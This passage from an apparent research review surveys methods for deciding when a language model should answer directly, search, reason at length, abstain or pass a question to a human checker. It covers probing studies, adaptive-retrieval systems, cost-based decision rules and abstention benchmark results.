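Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they can do, while the two probing studies conclude that models recognise their limits but don't act accordingly. The results don't conflict, because Zeng and colleagues observed tool calls, and a model that misjudges its ability can make the same calls as one that has an accurate internal signal but doesn't act on it. Both lines of research include arithmetic and mathematics problems, and in both, the calls are a poor match for when a tool is needed.

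A third possibility is that the probe has information the model lacks. A model's hidden states presumably encode the fact that 867 × 671 multiplies two three-digit numbers. A probe trained on many labelled failures can learn that this model usually gets such products wrong. The model may represent the size of the numbers without estimating its own reliability, in which case it has no such estimate to ignore.

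One result suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When2Tool trained Qwen3-4B itself on examples with direct answers where it had succeeded and tool calls where it had failed. The model made 0.94 calls per task before training, 0.95 after 900 examples and 1.00 after 6,000. Training on its own outcomes was therefore not enough to change the model's choices, though a different training method might have worked.

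Their other checks don't settle whether the probe detects the model's assessment of its own ability or only how difficult the task looks. They trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At similar numbers of calls, it led to 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's failures. They acknowledge that the probe may still rely on surface signs of difficulty. They also tested whether a probe trained on three environments in a category worked on all five, but that result combines the two new environments with the three used in training. The best evidence of a more general signal is that the When2Tool probe predicted failures on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.79 without retraining.

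### What a fair test needs

Text-only baselines are especially important here because the size of the numbers or a date in the question often reveals the need for a tool. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a classifier using only the text scored 94–95% at telling whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, mainly from the year mentioned. A probe of the model's hidden states scored 98.2%. For predicting whether the model would answer correctly, hidden states improved on the text-only classifier by about three points at most, which was within the noise.

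Other kinds of lookup have the same problem. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of agents that consult a stored memory, reports that the questions' word frequencies alone predicted its labels with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. Neither of the two probing studies of tool need gives a comparable figure for its own tasks.

Test tasks should also break the usual link between how a question looks and whether the model needs a tool to answer it. For example, 4,000 × 2,500 has as many digits as 4,837 × 2,569 but is much easier. Knowledge tasks should likewise ask for obscure facts about well-known names, instead of contrasting Paris with an invented treaty. Probes on four models beat the best text-only baseline by 20 to 24 points on the full set of 220 misleading queries from Choo and colleagues, some of which were worded as if the model had to look something up when it didn't. But the labels describe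 the query, not the model's ability, so the probes' lead could again come from how well the models understood the queries.

Even a baseline that reads the question may miss information in the rest of the prompt. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that kept 15 requests fixed and removed the requested tool from the list. The researchers then used the model's hidden state from before or after the removal to predict which other tool it would choose. In 21 cases across three models, only one of the two last-layer states gave the right prediction, and in 18 of those it was the state from after the removal. The hidden state therefore reflects the available tools as well as the request. Since each When2Tool environment has its own tools, a baseline for that test should see the tool list too.

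The strongest design keeps the questions the same and varies whether the model needs to search. Researchers could teach one copy of a model a set of obscure facts, leave another copy untaught, and give both the same questions and search tool. A baseline that uses only the question text would make the same prediction for both copies, while a probe that measures the model's knowledge should predict a need for search only in the untaught copy. Researchers could also measure how much the tool helps by asking each question with and without it, as *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) does with questions that don't require the available tool.

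## Choosing between a direct answer, a search and longer reasoning

A system that can answer directly, search or reason at length has to compare how well each option would work on a given question. Most of the forecasts described so far estimate the chance of success for just one option, usually the direct answer. Systems that search selectively mostly rely on the same kind of forecast, and in the broadest comparison they were only slightly more accurate than a system that always searched.

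### Comparing the options

Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let *c*(*t*) be the cost of treatment *t* on the same scale. For question *q*, the best choice is the treatment with the highest value of

value(*q*, *t*) = P(correct with *t*) − *c*(*t*)

This rule is the same as the one for routing among models by predicted success, except that it chooses how to answer instead of which model to use. Suppose the penalty is zero for a direct answer, 0.05 for longer reasoning and 0.10 for a search. The chances of success in the table are invented.

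| Question | Direct answer | Longer reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure person's birth year | 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.85 − 0.10 = **0.75** |
| A word problem | 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.05 = **0.85** | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 |
| The capital of a famous country | **0.98** | 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 | 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87 |

The system should search for the birth year, reason through the word problem and name the capital right away. The predicted chances that a direct answer would be correct, 0.30 for the birth year and 0.40 for the word problem, don't show which question needs a search and which needs reasoning. Predicting whether a question needs recall or reasoning would separate those two, but it would group the birth year with the capital, which doesn't need a search.

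The forecasts don't have to be exact. Search remains the best choice for the birth year as long as its chance of success stays above 0.40. For the capital, a direct answer would be the best choice even with no penalty for searching, because searches occasionally return misleading results.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, split the chance of success with search into two parts: the chance that the search finds the right passage, and the chance that the model then answers correctly from it. They search only if

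P(passage found) × P(correct, given the passage) > P(correct without search)

If a search finds the right passage 70% of the time and the model uses it correctly 90% of the time, searching produces a correct answer 63% of the time. Searching is then worthwhile only for questions the model would get right less than 63% of the time on its own. This comparison leaves out the time and computation a search takes. It also assumes that the model never answers correctly after reading the wrong passages, which makes search look slightly worse than it is. Even so, the decision depends partly on the search tool and the documents, and a model's hidden states presumably contain little information about either.

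### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes a way to choose between search and reasoning on factual questions. The system would compute two scores from the model's hidden states in a single pass over the question. A high score for missing knowledge would trigger a search, and a high score for conflicting knowledge would trigger written reasoning. If both scores were low, the model would answer directly.

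Their examples come from football. A model's training data may contain very little about who coaches Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, so the model needs to look the name up. The data probably contains several names for Chelsea's coach, each correct at some time. Reasoning could help there, because the model can list the coaches it can recall and pick the most recent.

A probe would learn each score from counts in the model's training data. The fewer times a fact appears, the higher the score for missing knowledge. The score for conflict is the entropy of the competing answers:

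*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of mentions that give answer *i*. *H* is 0 if every mention names the same coach and 2 if four coaches each account for a quarter of the mentions.

The link between these scores and the right treatment is plausible but uncertain. When a question has several answers, it is often because the answer changes over time. If Chelsea has hired someone since the model's training ended, the model needs to search, however well it reasons about the names it has seen. A model may also have stored a fact that is rare. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts they took from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, and that reasoning helped it recall many of them. The scores also wouldn't work for reasoning questions. The answer to a new word problem appears nowhere in the training data, so a probe that predicted the count correctly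 would lead the model to search.

In a preliminary experiment on Natural Questions, Dey and colleagues used two existing measures of uncertainty to trigger searches by Llama-2-7b-chat, an old and small model. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The weighted entropy production rate uses the model's uncertainty about individual tokens as it writes.

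| Trigger for searching | Gain over never searching | Gain over always searching |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Weighted entropy production rate | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |

The statistically significant gains show that selective search can beat both fixed policies. But the experiment didn't include either of the proposed probes or use conflict to trigger reasoning. Semantic entropy also requires generating several answers before the decision, so it loses the advantage of a single pass. A proper test would answer every question once directly, once with search and once with longer reasoning, then check whether the score for missing knowledge predicts the gain from search and the score for conflict predicts the gain from reasoning.

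### Deciding from the question alone

In an early method, described in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured the popularity of a question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views, and searched only if these fell below a cutoff. They tested the method on PopQA, their set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Without searching, GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A 6-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on those 4,000, at about 15%, so making models larger had mostly improved their knowledge of popular subjects.

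Search helped most with questions about obscure subjects. On questions about famous ones, it sometimes made large models less accurate by supplying misleading passages. Searching only for some questions improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. The decision to search comes before the model processes the question, but it depends on the kind of fact requested as well as the subject. For example, a subject's popularity hardly predicted success on questions about which country something is in, probably because models can often guess the country from a name.

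A subject's popularity also predicts recall better for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three popularity levels and measured what share of the reference facts about them each model produced. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 24% for the least popular subjects to 39% for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed between 6% and 8%, so a popularity cutoff would be of little use with that model.

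#### How many searches a question needs

Adaptive-RAG, which Jeong and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts questions by complexity. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three classes: questions to answer directly, questions that need one search and questions that need several rounds of searching. A small text classifier chooses the class before the main model starts. The classifier learns from which strategy succeeded, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so its labels reflect which strategy helped more than what type of question was asked.

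*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) retested Adaptive-RAG with Llama 3.1 8B. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, Adaptive-RAG reached 45.4% accuracy, averaging 2.6 searches per question. A system that kept searching as it reasoned got the same accuracy with 4.4 searches, and one that always searched once got 37.4%. But on Natural Questions, Adaptive-RAG searched almost every time and did no better than always searching.

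The researchers also measured how well the classifier's decisions predicted whether Llama could answer alone. The AUROC was 0.71 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but close to chance on Natural Questions (0.54) and TriviaQA (0.49). The classifier could recognise a question with several parts from its wording, but it could not reliably tell from the wording of a single-fact question whether Llama knew the fact.

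#### Sorting by type or by what worked

Systems that choose between two kinds of search provide a useful test of type prediction. Ordinary search fetches passages that resemble the question. Graph search first turns the documents into a network of people, places and other things, then follows the links between them. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary search did better on questions about single facts and graph search did better on questions that need several steps. They therefore had a language model classify questions as "fact-based" or "reasoning-based", and used ordinary search for the first type and graph search for the second. Many of their reasoning-based questions are mixed by the stricter definition, because answering them requires looking up several facts and connecting them.

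Guo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *R²ADAPTER*, compared that prompt with a small text classifier trained on outcomes. They ran both kinds of search on 14,969 difficult HotpotQA questions and recorded which one ranked the relevant documents higher. The two searches did equally well on 81.9% of the questions. The classifier estimated how suitable each search was, and the system used graph search only if its score exceeded the other's by a set margin. This is close to comparing expected benefits, with benefit measured by the ranking of documents instead of the correctness of the answer.

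The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on three sets of multi-step questions. HippoRAG 2 and GraphRAG are graph search systems.

| How the system chose | With HippoRAG 2 | With GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search every time | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Graph search every time | 55.4 | 43.3 |
| Prompt that sorts by question type | 52.0 | 45.6 |
| Classifier trained on what worked | 55.1 | 47.6 |

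With HippoRAG 2, the classifier kept nearly all the benefit of graph search, while the prompt kept less than a fifth. Both sent a similar share of questions to graph search on average, so the classifier was better at choosing which questions to send. Training on thousands of labelled examples gave it an advantage over the prompt, which used none. But those examples came from HotpotQA, and the classifier's lead was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 64.8% against 59.4%, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of its training dataset.

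The GraphRAG results show that such labels depend heavily on the tool. The classifier had learned when HippoRAG 2 was worth using, but GraphRAG was much weaker on these questions. Using ordinary search every time would have beaten both ways of choosing. Both methods choose before the model answers, but only between types of search, so they can't show whether a question needs a search at all.

#### Asking the model whether it needs to search

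A system can also prompt a language model to say whether a question requires a search. Chen and colleagues tried this on five sets of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered yes for only 0.1% of the questions, although it got just 22.8% right without a search. Qwen2.5-72B answered yes for 51.4%. Searching only for those questions gave an accuracy of 38.5%, compared with 38.8% when searching for every question, so it avoided nearly half the searches with almost no loss of accuracy.

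The 72-billion-parameter model's decisions about when to search were much less useful for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy was 32.0% when it followed those decisions, compared with 35.8% when it always searched. Presumably the larger model skipped searches for facts that it could recall but the smaller one couldn't.

#### Counting names in the training data

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts how often the names in a question appear in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on about 4 trillion tokens. If the average count is below 1,000, the system searches before the model answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, OLMo-2-7B gave exactly the right answer 20.1% of the time without searching and 23.7% of the time when it searched once for every question. With this check, it reached 27.6% and averaged 0.76 searches per question.

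Averaging the counts can hide an obscure name. If a question mentions a film that appears 10 times in the training data and an actor who appears 10,000 times, the average is 5,005, so the system doesn't search. The check would also fail to trigger a search for an obscure fact about a famous person. Familiarity causes the same error in models' own first impressions, and more accurate name counts wouldn't prevent it.

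### Deciding once the answer has begun

Min and colleagues' system also checks claims while the model writes. A small model extracts the claims from each sentence, and the system looks up whether the two names in a claim ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the training data. If they never do, the system runs a search and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, a model confidently named Mario Camerini as the director of a film he did not direct. Camerini and the film never appeared together in the training data, so the check caught the error.

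Together, the two checks raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 32.7%, with 2.6 searches per question. Removing the sentence check lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and removing the count of names lowered it by 2.5. The sentence check also catches some errors about famous subjects, although two names can appear together for reasons unrelated to the claim.

The counts from OLMo-2's data also helped other models. GPT-5-chat scored 50.1% without searching, 51.0% when it always searched once, and 59.7% with both checks. Min and colleagues suggest that large training collections overlap enough for one to substitute for another. The signal therefore depends only on how well documented a claim is, not on information about the particular model.

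#### A draft of 20 tokens

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, have the model write the first 20 tokens of an answer without searching. At each token, their method, called TARG, takes the gap *g* between the model's raw scores for its two most likely next tokens. The uncertainty of the draft is the average

*U* = (1/20) Σ exp(−*g*ₜ / 3)

Two equally likely tokens have a gap of 0 and contribute 1 to the sum. A gap of 3 contributes 0.37 and a gap of 9 contributes 0.05. The system searches if *U* is above a cutoff.

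On PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without searching and 14.6% when it always searched. TARG searched for 12.4% of the questions and reached 23.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, TARG raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.8% while searching for only 0.1% of the questions. Those searches can't account for more than 0.1 points of the gain, so almost all of it must have another cause, such as a difference in how the model generated its answers with and without TARG. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 3.8 points with searches on only 0.8% of the questions, so most of that gain must also have another cause.

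There is stronger evidence that constant searching did harm, since it lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA to 67.6%. When search results mislead a model this often, any method that rarely searches will look good compared with one that always searches.

Wang and colleagues assume that search helps on average above some level of *U* and does no good on average below it, which is what makes uncertainty useful for deciding whether to search. This assumption could easily fail, because searching won't help with the subjects the model is least sure of if the documents don't cover them.

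A 20-token draft takes little compute, but it will often contain the whole answer to a trivia question. TARG therefore evaluates an answer the model has already started, as do the measures that Dey and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues' system waits until the answer is complete and uses the average log probability of its tokens. With Qwen2.5-72B, it searched for 70.5% of questions and got 40.3% right, compared with 38.8% for searching every time. It also used a different method of finding documents, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the better trigger.

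### Whether the model's own uncertainty adds anything

Two studies from 2025 allow a fairer comparison because they used the same model, the same search tool and the same 500 questions from each of six datasets. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 35 methods, including 27 measures of the model's uncertainty about an answer it had already produced. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues trained classifiers on features such as the popularity of the names in a question, how often they appear in a collection of text, and whether the question asks for a count or a comparison.

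The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. The column for question features leaves out the model's ratings of its own knowledge and the relevance of documents the system has already fetched, because both groups of features need more than the question. The last column assumes perfect knowledge of when the direct answer is wrong.

| Questions | Never search | Always search | Best question feature | Best uncertainty measure | Search only if the direct answer is wrong |
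|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 16.4 |

The uncertainty measures did slightly better on five of the six datasets, but the largest lead was 2.2 points, or 11 questions. The table shows the best measure for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, and there were many more uncertainty measures than groups of question features to choose from, which alone would give the uncertainty measures some advantage. The five main measures predicted only modestly well whether the model knew the answer, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74. The uncertainty measures also require the model to answer once before the decision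 and again after any search.

Both approaches largely learned whether always searching or never searching suited each dataset. The classifier based on how often names appear in text searched for 99% of SQuAD questions, where searching helps, and 4% of TriviaQA questions, where it does slight harm on average. The best uncertainty measures followed a similar pattern. An operator could get most of that benefit by trying both policies on a sample of questions and keeping the better one.

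#### Combining the two kinds of information

When Marina and colleagues added uncertainty to a set of features that excluded popularity and word frequency, accuracy rose on all six datasets, by between 0.4 and 1.6 points. When they added it to the full set, accuracy rose on four datasets and fell on two. They conclude that uncertainty adds nothing to their other features because the two kinds of information overlap, but these results don't clearly support that.

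These changes amount to two to eight questions per dataset, so the model's uncertainty may add a little, but the study can't establish that it does. Uncertainty seems to matter more for simple questions. On TriviaQA, the five most useful features in the combined classifier were all measures of uncertainty. On MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions, question type and document relevance mattered more.

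The combined classifiers also had no practical advantage. They used one search for every question, presumably because measuring a document's relevance requires fetching it. They could only determine whether the model received the search results.

#### Why a perfect success prediction would still waste searches

The last column of the table shows the results if a system could perfectly predict whether the model will answer correctly without a search. On Natural Questions, the system would search for the 55.4% of questions that the model gets wrong alone, raising accuracy by 16.2 points. The other 39.2% of questions would stay wrong, so the system would run more than two useless searches for every useful one. If it could instead perfectly predict which wrong answers a search would correct, it would reach the same accuracy by searching for only 16.2% of the questions.

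Always searching was 11.2 points less accurate than the perfect policy on Natural Questions, so search replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 11.2% of the questions. On TriviaQA, search corrected a wrong answer on 10.0% of the questions and spoiled a correct one on 12.6%. The net effect of searching is small on these datasets because large gains and losses nearly cancel out, so a method that could predict when search would help or harm could improve accuracy a lot. Neither study trained a classifier to predict the two outcomes separately.

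### Learning when to reason at length

Developers can train a model to choose whether to write out its reasoning. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes systems such as AdaptThink and Thinkless, in which the model either starts a long reasoning section or answers directly. The model learns this choice through reinforcement learning, so nobody has to label questions as recall or reasoning. If the training rewards correct answers and penalizes length, the model should learn to reason whenever reasoning raises its chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty.

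Researchers have tested these systems mostly on mathematics, and it is unclear whether the models reason more on harder questions in science or general knowledge. A model trained this way could learn to skip reasoning on short factual questions because they don't resemble the problems on which training rewarded reasoning. Its answers would then be less accurate, since reasoning often helps models recall single facts.

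*When to Think Deeply* (2026) describes a system that decides after the model has given a quick answer. The system estimates whether longer reasoning would correct that answer often enough to justify the extra tokens. The quick answer provides evidence that the question alone does not. If it uses a fiftieth as many tokens as the reasoning, writing it first adds only 2% to the tokens used on questions that need both. This approach would work poorly if the first step took a lot of time or compute, but a direct answer usually takes little of either.

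Longer reasoning can also lead a model to search less. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) reports on Search-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search while it answers. When the model was trained with its reasoning mode on, it searched less and wrote much more, and its average accuracy was slightly lower. The losses were larger on several sets of multi-step questions. Doubling the limit on reasoning didn't help, because the model used the extra space to reason more. Training can therefore teach a model to favour reasoning even where searching would help more.

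### Deciding during the reasoning

Tang and colleagues point out that a system that decides whether to search before it has any evidence can't observe its own mistakes, because it would have to run the search it decided against to find out whether that search would have helped. Deciding this early is also a problem for multi-step questions, which may not contain the name the system needs to look up.

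Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, give the example of a question asking who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model first recalls the year, 1989, with little uncertainty and doesn't search. It then names *Driving Miss Daisy* with more uncertainty and searches to check. A later search finds the director. Because the original question doesn't name the film, searching with it might return pages about Berlin.

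Their system divides the reasoning into steps of about 127 tokens and scores each one:

score = 0.40 × stated doubt + 0.35 × uncertain coverage + 0.25 × disagreement

The score is a weighted combination of three measures of uncertainty. The first is the model's doubt about its current conclusion, measured by prompting it to rate its confidence. The second is uncertainty about coverage, which is present when the documents contain little about the names in the reasoning step or when those names are ambiguous. The third is how much three alternative continuations differ. The researchers chose the weights so that the score would track how much a search improved the answer, and the correlation was 0.72. A small network then uses the score, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches to decide whether to search. Its training rewarded accurate answers and subtracted a penalty for each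 search and for delay, which applies the expected-benefit rule at every step.

The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MuSiQue. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, so it gives partial credit.

| When the system searched | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 48.7 |
| Once, before reasoning | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| At random steps | 1.8 | 62.7 |
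| After each sentence | 3.4 | 65.4 |
| When the trained system chose | 1.8 | 71.2 |

The comparison with random timing is the most informative because the number of searches is the same, and choosing the moment well raised the score by 8.5 points. Well-timed searching also beat searching after each sentence, with about half as many searches, so a badly timed search can do harm as well as waste effort. In the failures the researchers examined, searches had often interrupted the model while it was still working out an approach, or contradicted reasoning that was already sound.

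The system's advantage over searching after each sentence grew from 3.2 points on two-step questions to 8.4 points on four-step questions. A version trained on HotpotQA still scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, so what it had learned about when to search was not specific to one dataset.

When a question asks for an obscure person's birth year, the system gains little by waiting to search, because the question already contains the name to look up. On a four-step question, a forecast made at the start can at best show that the model will need help at some point. The model has to begin reasoning before anyone can tell what it should look up.

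## Declining to answer or passing the question to a person

A system that predicts its answer will be wrong can decline the question or pass it to a person. Whether it should do either depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, compared with the harm of leaving the question unanswered or the time a person would spend on it. Researchers have tested both options, but their systems for sharing work with people estimate the chance of error after the model has answered, not from the question alone.

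### Answering only above a cutoff

In selective prediction, a system answers a question only if its predicted chance of success is above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces the number of answers and, if the prediction is informative, the error rate among them. Researchers plot this error rate against coverage, the share of questions answered, with one point for each cutoff.

Suppose a model would get 20 of 100 reasoning questions wrong, and the system withholds the 20 answers with the lowest scores. If the scores are no better than chance, the system withholds 4 wrong answers and 16 correct ones on average. That leaves 16 errors in 80 answers, so the error rate is still 20%, and on average it would stay there wherever the operator put the cutoff. If the withheld answers include half the errors, 10 remain in 80, or 12.5%. With perfect scores, none remain.

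The right cutoff for answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than declining. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a rule that Chow published in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for declining, the system should answer when its chance of being right is at least 1 − λ. With λ at 0.1, it should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

### When a human check is worth its cost

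Passing an answer to a person differs from declining because the person can also make mistakes. Suppose an error that reaches the user costs 10, a check costs 1, and the checker misses 5% of errors. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, releasing it unchecked costs 10*p* on average. Checking it costs 1 for the checker's time plus 0.05 × 10*p* for the errors that slip through. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

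10*p* > 1 + 0.5*p*

which means when *p* is above 1/9.5, or about 10.5%. In general, the threshold is

*p* > *c* / (*L*(1 − *m*))

where *c* is the cost of a check, *L* the cost of an error and *m* the share of errors the checker misses.

This calculation assumes that the checker never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If it also made 5% of correct answers wrong, a check would cost 1.5 on average regardless of *p*, and the threshold would rise to 15%.

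The rule needs an accurate probability as well as a good ranking. If the estimated chance of error is 5% but the true chance is 20%, the system will release answers that it should have sent for checking. The success forecasts described earlier often had this fault on new topics, even when they ranked the answers well.

#### A checker with limited time

A threshold of 10.5% is too low if it sends the checker more answers than they can review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a queueing problem. Sending one more answer for review takes up the checker's time and makes later answers wait, so the threshold should rise as the queue grows.

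In one version of their model, the checker finishes a review in each time step with probability μ, and each waiting answer adds a cost of *w* per step. The average cost of clearing a queue of *b* answers is then *wb*(*b* + 1)/2μ, so adding one more answer raises it by *w*(*b* + 1)/μ. If *w* is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the increase is 0.2 for an empty queue and 2 for a queue of nine. Adding these to the cost of a check in the example above raises the threshold to 12.6% for the empty queue and 31.6% for the queue of nine. The threshold would usually be higher still if new answers kept arriving, because they would have to wait too.

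The system also gets feedback only on the answers that someone reviews. If it wrongly rates a group of answers as reliable, it will stop sending them for review and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of each group's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. They tested the method with Qwen models on mathematical and medical questions, but with simulated experts who were assumed to be always right.

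#### A score that works only for facts

Suppose a model answers 100 recall questions and 100 reasoning questions, gets 20 of each wrong, and a person has time to check 40 of the answers. The system's score identifies every wrong recall answer but is no better than chance on reasoning answers. If the system flags 20 answers of each type, the person sees all 20 wrong recall answers and about 4 of the wrong reasoning answers. About 16 errors remain among the 160 unchecked answers, an error rate of 10%, half the original. All of them are in the 80 unchecked reasoning answers, where the error rate is still 20%.

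An operator who looked only at the combined error rate would miss this. It could easily happen, because the correctness direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia performed close to chance on school word problems.

The result also depends on the error probability the system assigns to the reasoning answers. If it correctly assigns each a 20% chance of error, all 100 are above the 10.5% threshold, and the system would send them all to the checker if the checker had time. If it assigns each a 5% chance, it sends none, and all 20 errors reach users. When the score doesn't distinguish between reasoning questions, the system can use only their average error rate, so it should send all of them or none.

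Type prediction lets an operator draw a separate curve and set a separate cutoff for each type of question, even though it doesn't predict success. The separate curves would quickly show that the score doesn't work for reasoning.

### Questions nobody can answer

Tests of abstention often mix questions that nobody could answer definitely with questions that have an answer the model being tested can't produce. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline, and sorts them into six overlapping kinds. The table gives an example of each kind, all invented except the one about a dog's dose, which comes from the paper.

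| Kind of question | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How much prednisone should my dog get at 5 mg/kg? | Asking for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | Who won the final? | Asking which final |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Correcting the premise |
| Out-of-date knowledge | Who coaches Chelsea now? | A search |
| Subjective | Is city life better than country life? | Describing different views |
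| Unknown answer | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? | Explaining that nobody knows |

The question about Chelsea's coach has an answer, but the model may have learned an old one. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore count such a question as unanswerable only if the answer has changed since the model's training data ended. Questions of the other five kinds are mostly unanswerable no matter who is asked. A question about an obscure person's birth year or a very long multiplication fits none of the six kinds, because the answer exists and someone could find it.

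A forecast of whether a question needs recall or reasoning can help when the model simply doesn't know the answer. If the model is likely to fail on a recall question, the system can search, and decline if the search finds nothing. If it is likely to fail on a reasoning question, the system can use a calculator, allow longer reasoning or pass the question to someone who can check the steps. The forecast could also help with out-of-date knowledge, because the system must recognise that a question needs a stored fact before it can check whether that fact has changed.

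It helps much less with questions that nobody can answer. A type probe would probably label the question about the dog's dose as reasoning, since anyone who knows the dog's weight can do the multiplication. If the system responded with longer reasoning, the model would have more opportunity to invent a weight. To detect the problem, the system needs a separate check of whether the question contains all the information required to answer it.

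### Abstention after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025 and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, such as "I don't know", a request for clarification or a correction of a false premise. A small language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

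This share ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. A prompt that described when to abstain raised the share without making the models decline many more answerable questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. This is the most widely quoted result, but it comes from only two comparisons, DeepSeek R1 Distill with the Llama 3.3 70B model it was built from, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. When the researchers made GSM8K problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, the reasoning models often made up the missing details.

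Two other experiments support the result. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at successive stages of training and found that it abstained less often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They also varied the length of s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model was more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained just as often on the altered GSM8K problems and less often on another set of unanswerable word problems. Results for o1 were mixed. A plausible explanation is that the training rewarded correct answers and gave no credit for recognising that a question had no answer.

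#### Results from newer models

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and later results suggest that the effect of reasoning varies. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased. Across six models, abstention averaged 41.3% when the object named in the instruction was missing from the image, but 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models wrote at least as much when missing information made a question unanswerable as when the question was answerable.

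*HalluHard* (2026) reports the opposite for one family of models. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with its thinking mode on, especially when asked about little-known artworks and research papers, while DeepSeek's models showed the reverse trend. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a model trying to recall an obscure fact may find that it can't, whereas a model given an ambiguous instruction can always pick one meaning and continue. But this can't be a general rule, since Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning led GPT-5 mini to answer factual questions it had previously declined.

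Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question came in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain, and the other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The table's last column is calculated from the published figures.

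| Model | Abstained, right answer offered | Abstained, right answer removed | Share of answers that were wrong, right answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | about 40% |
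| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 42% |
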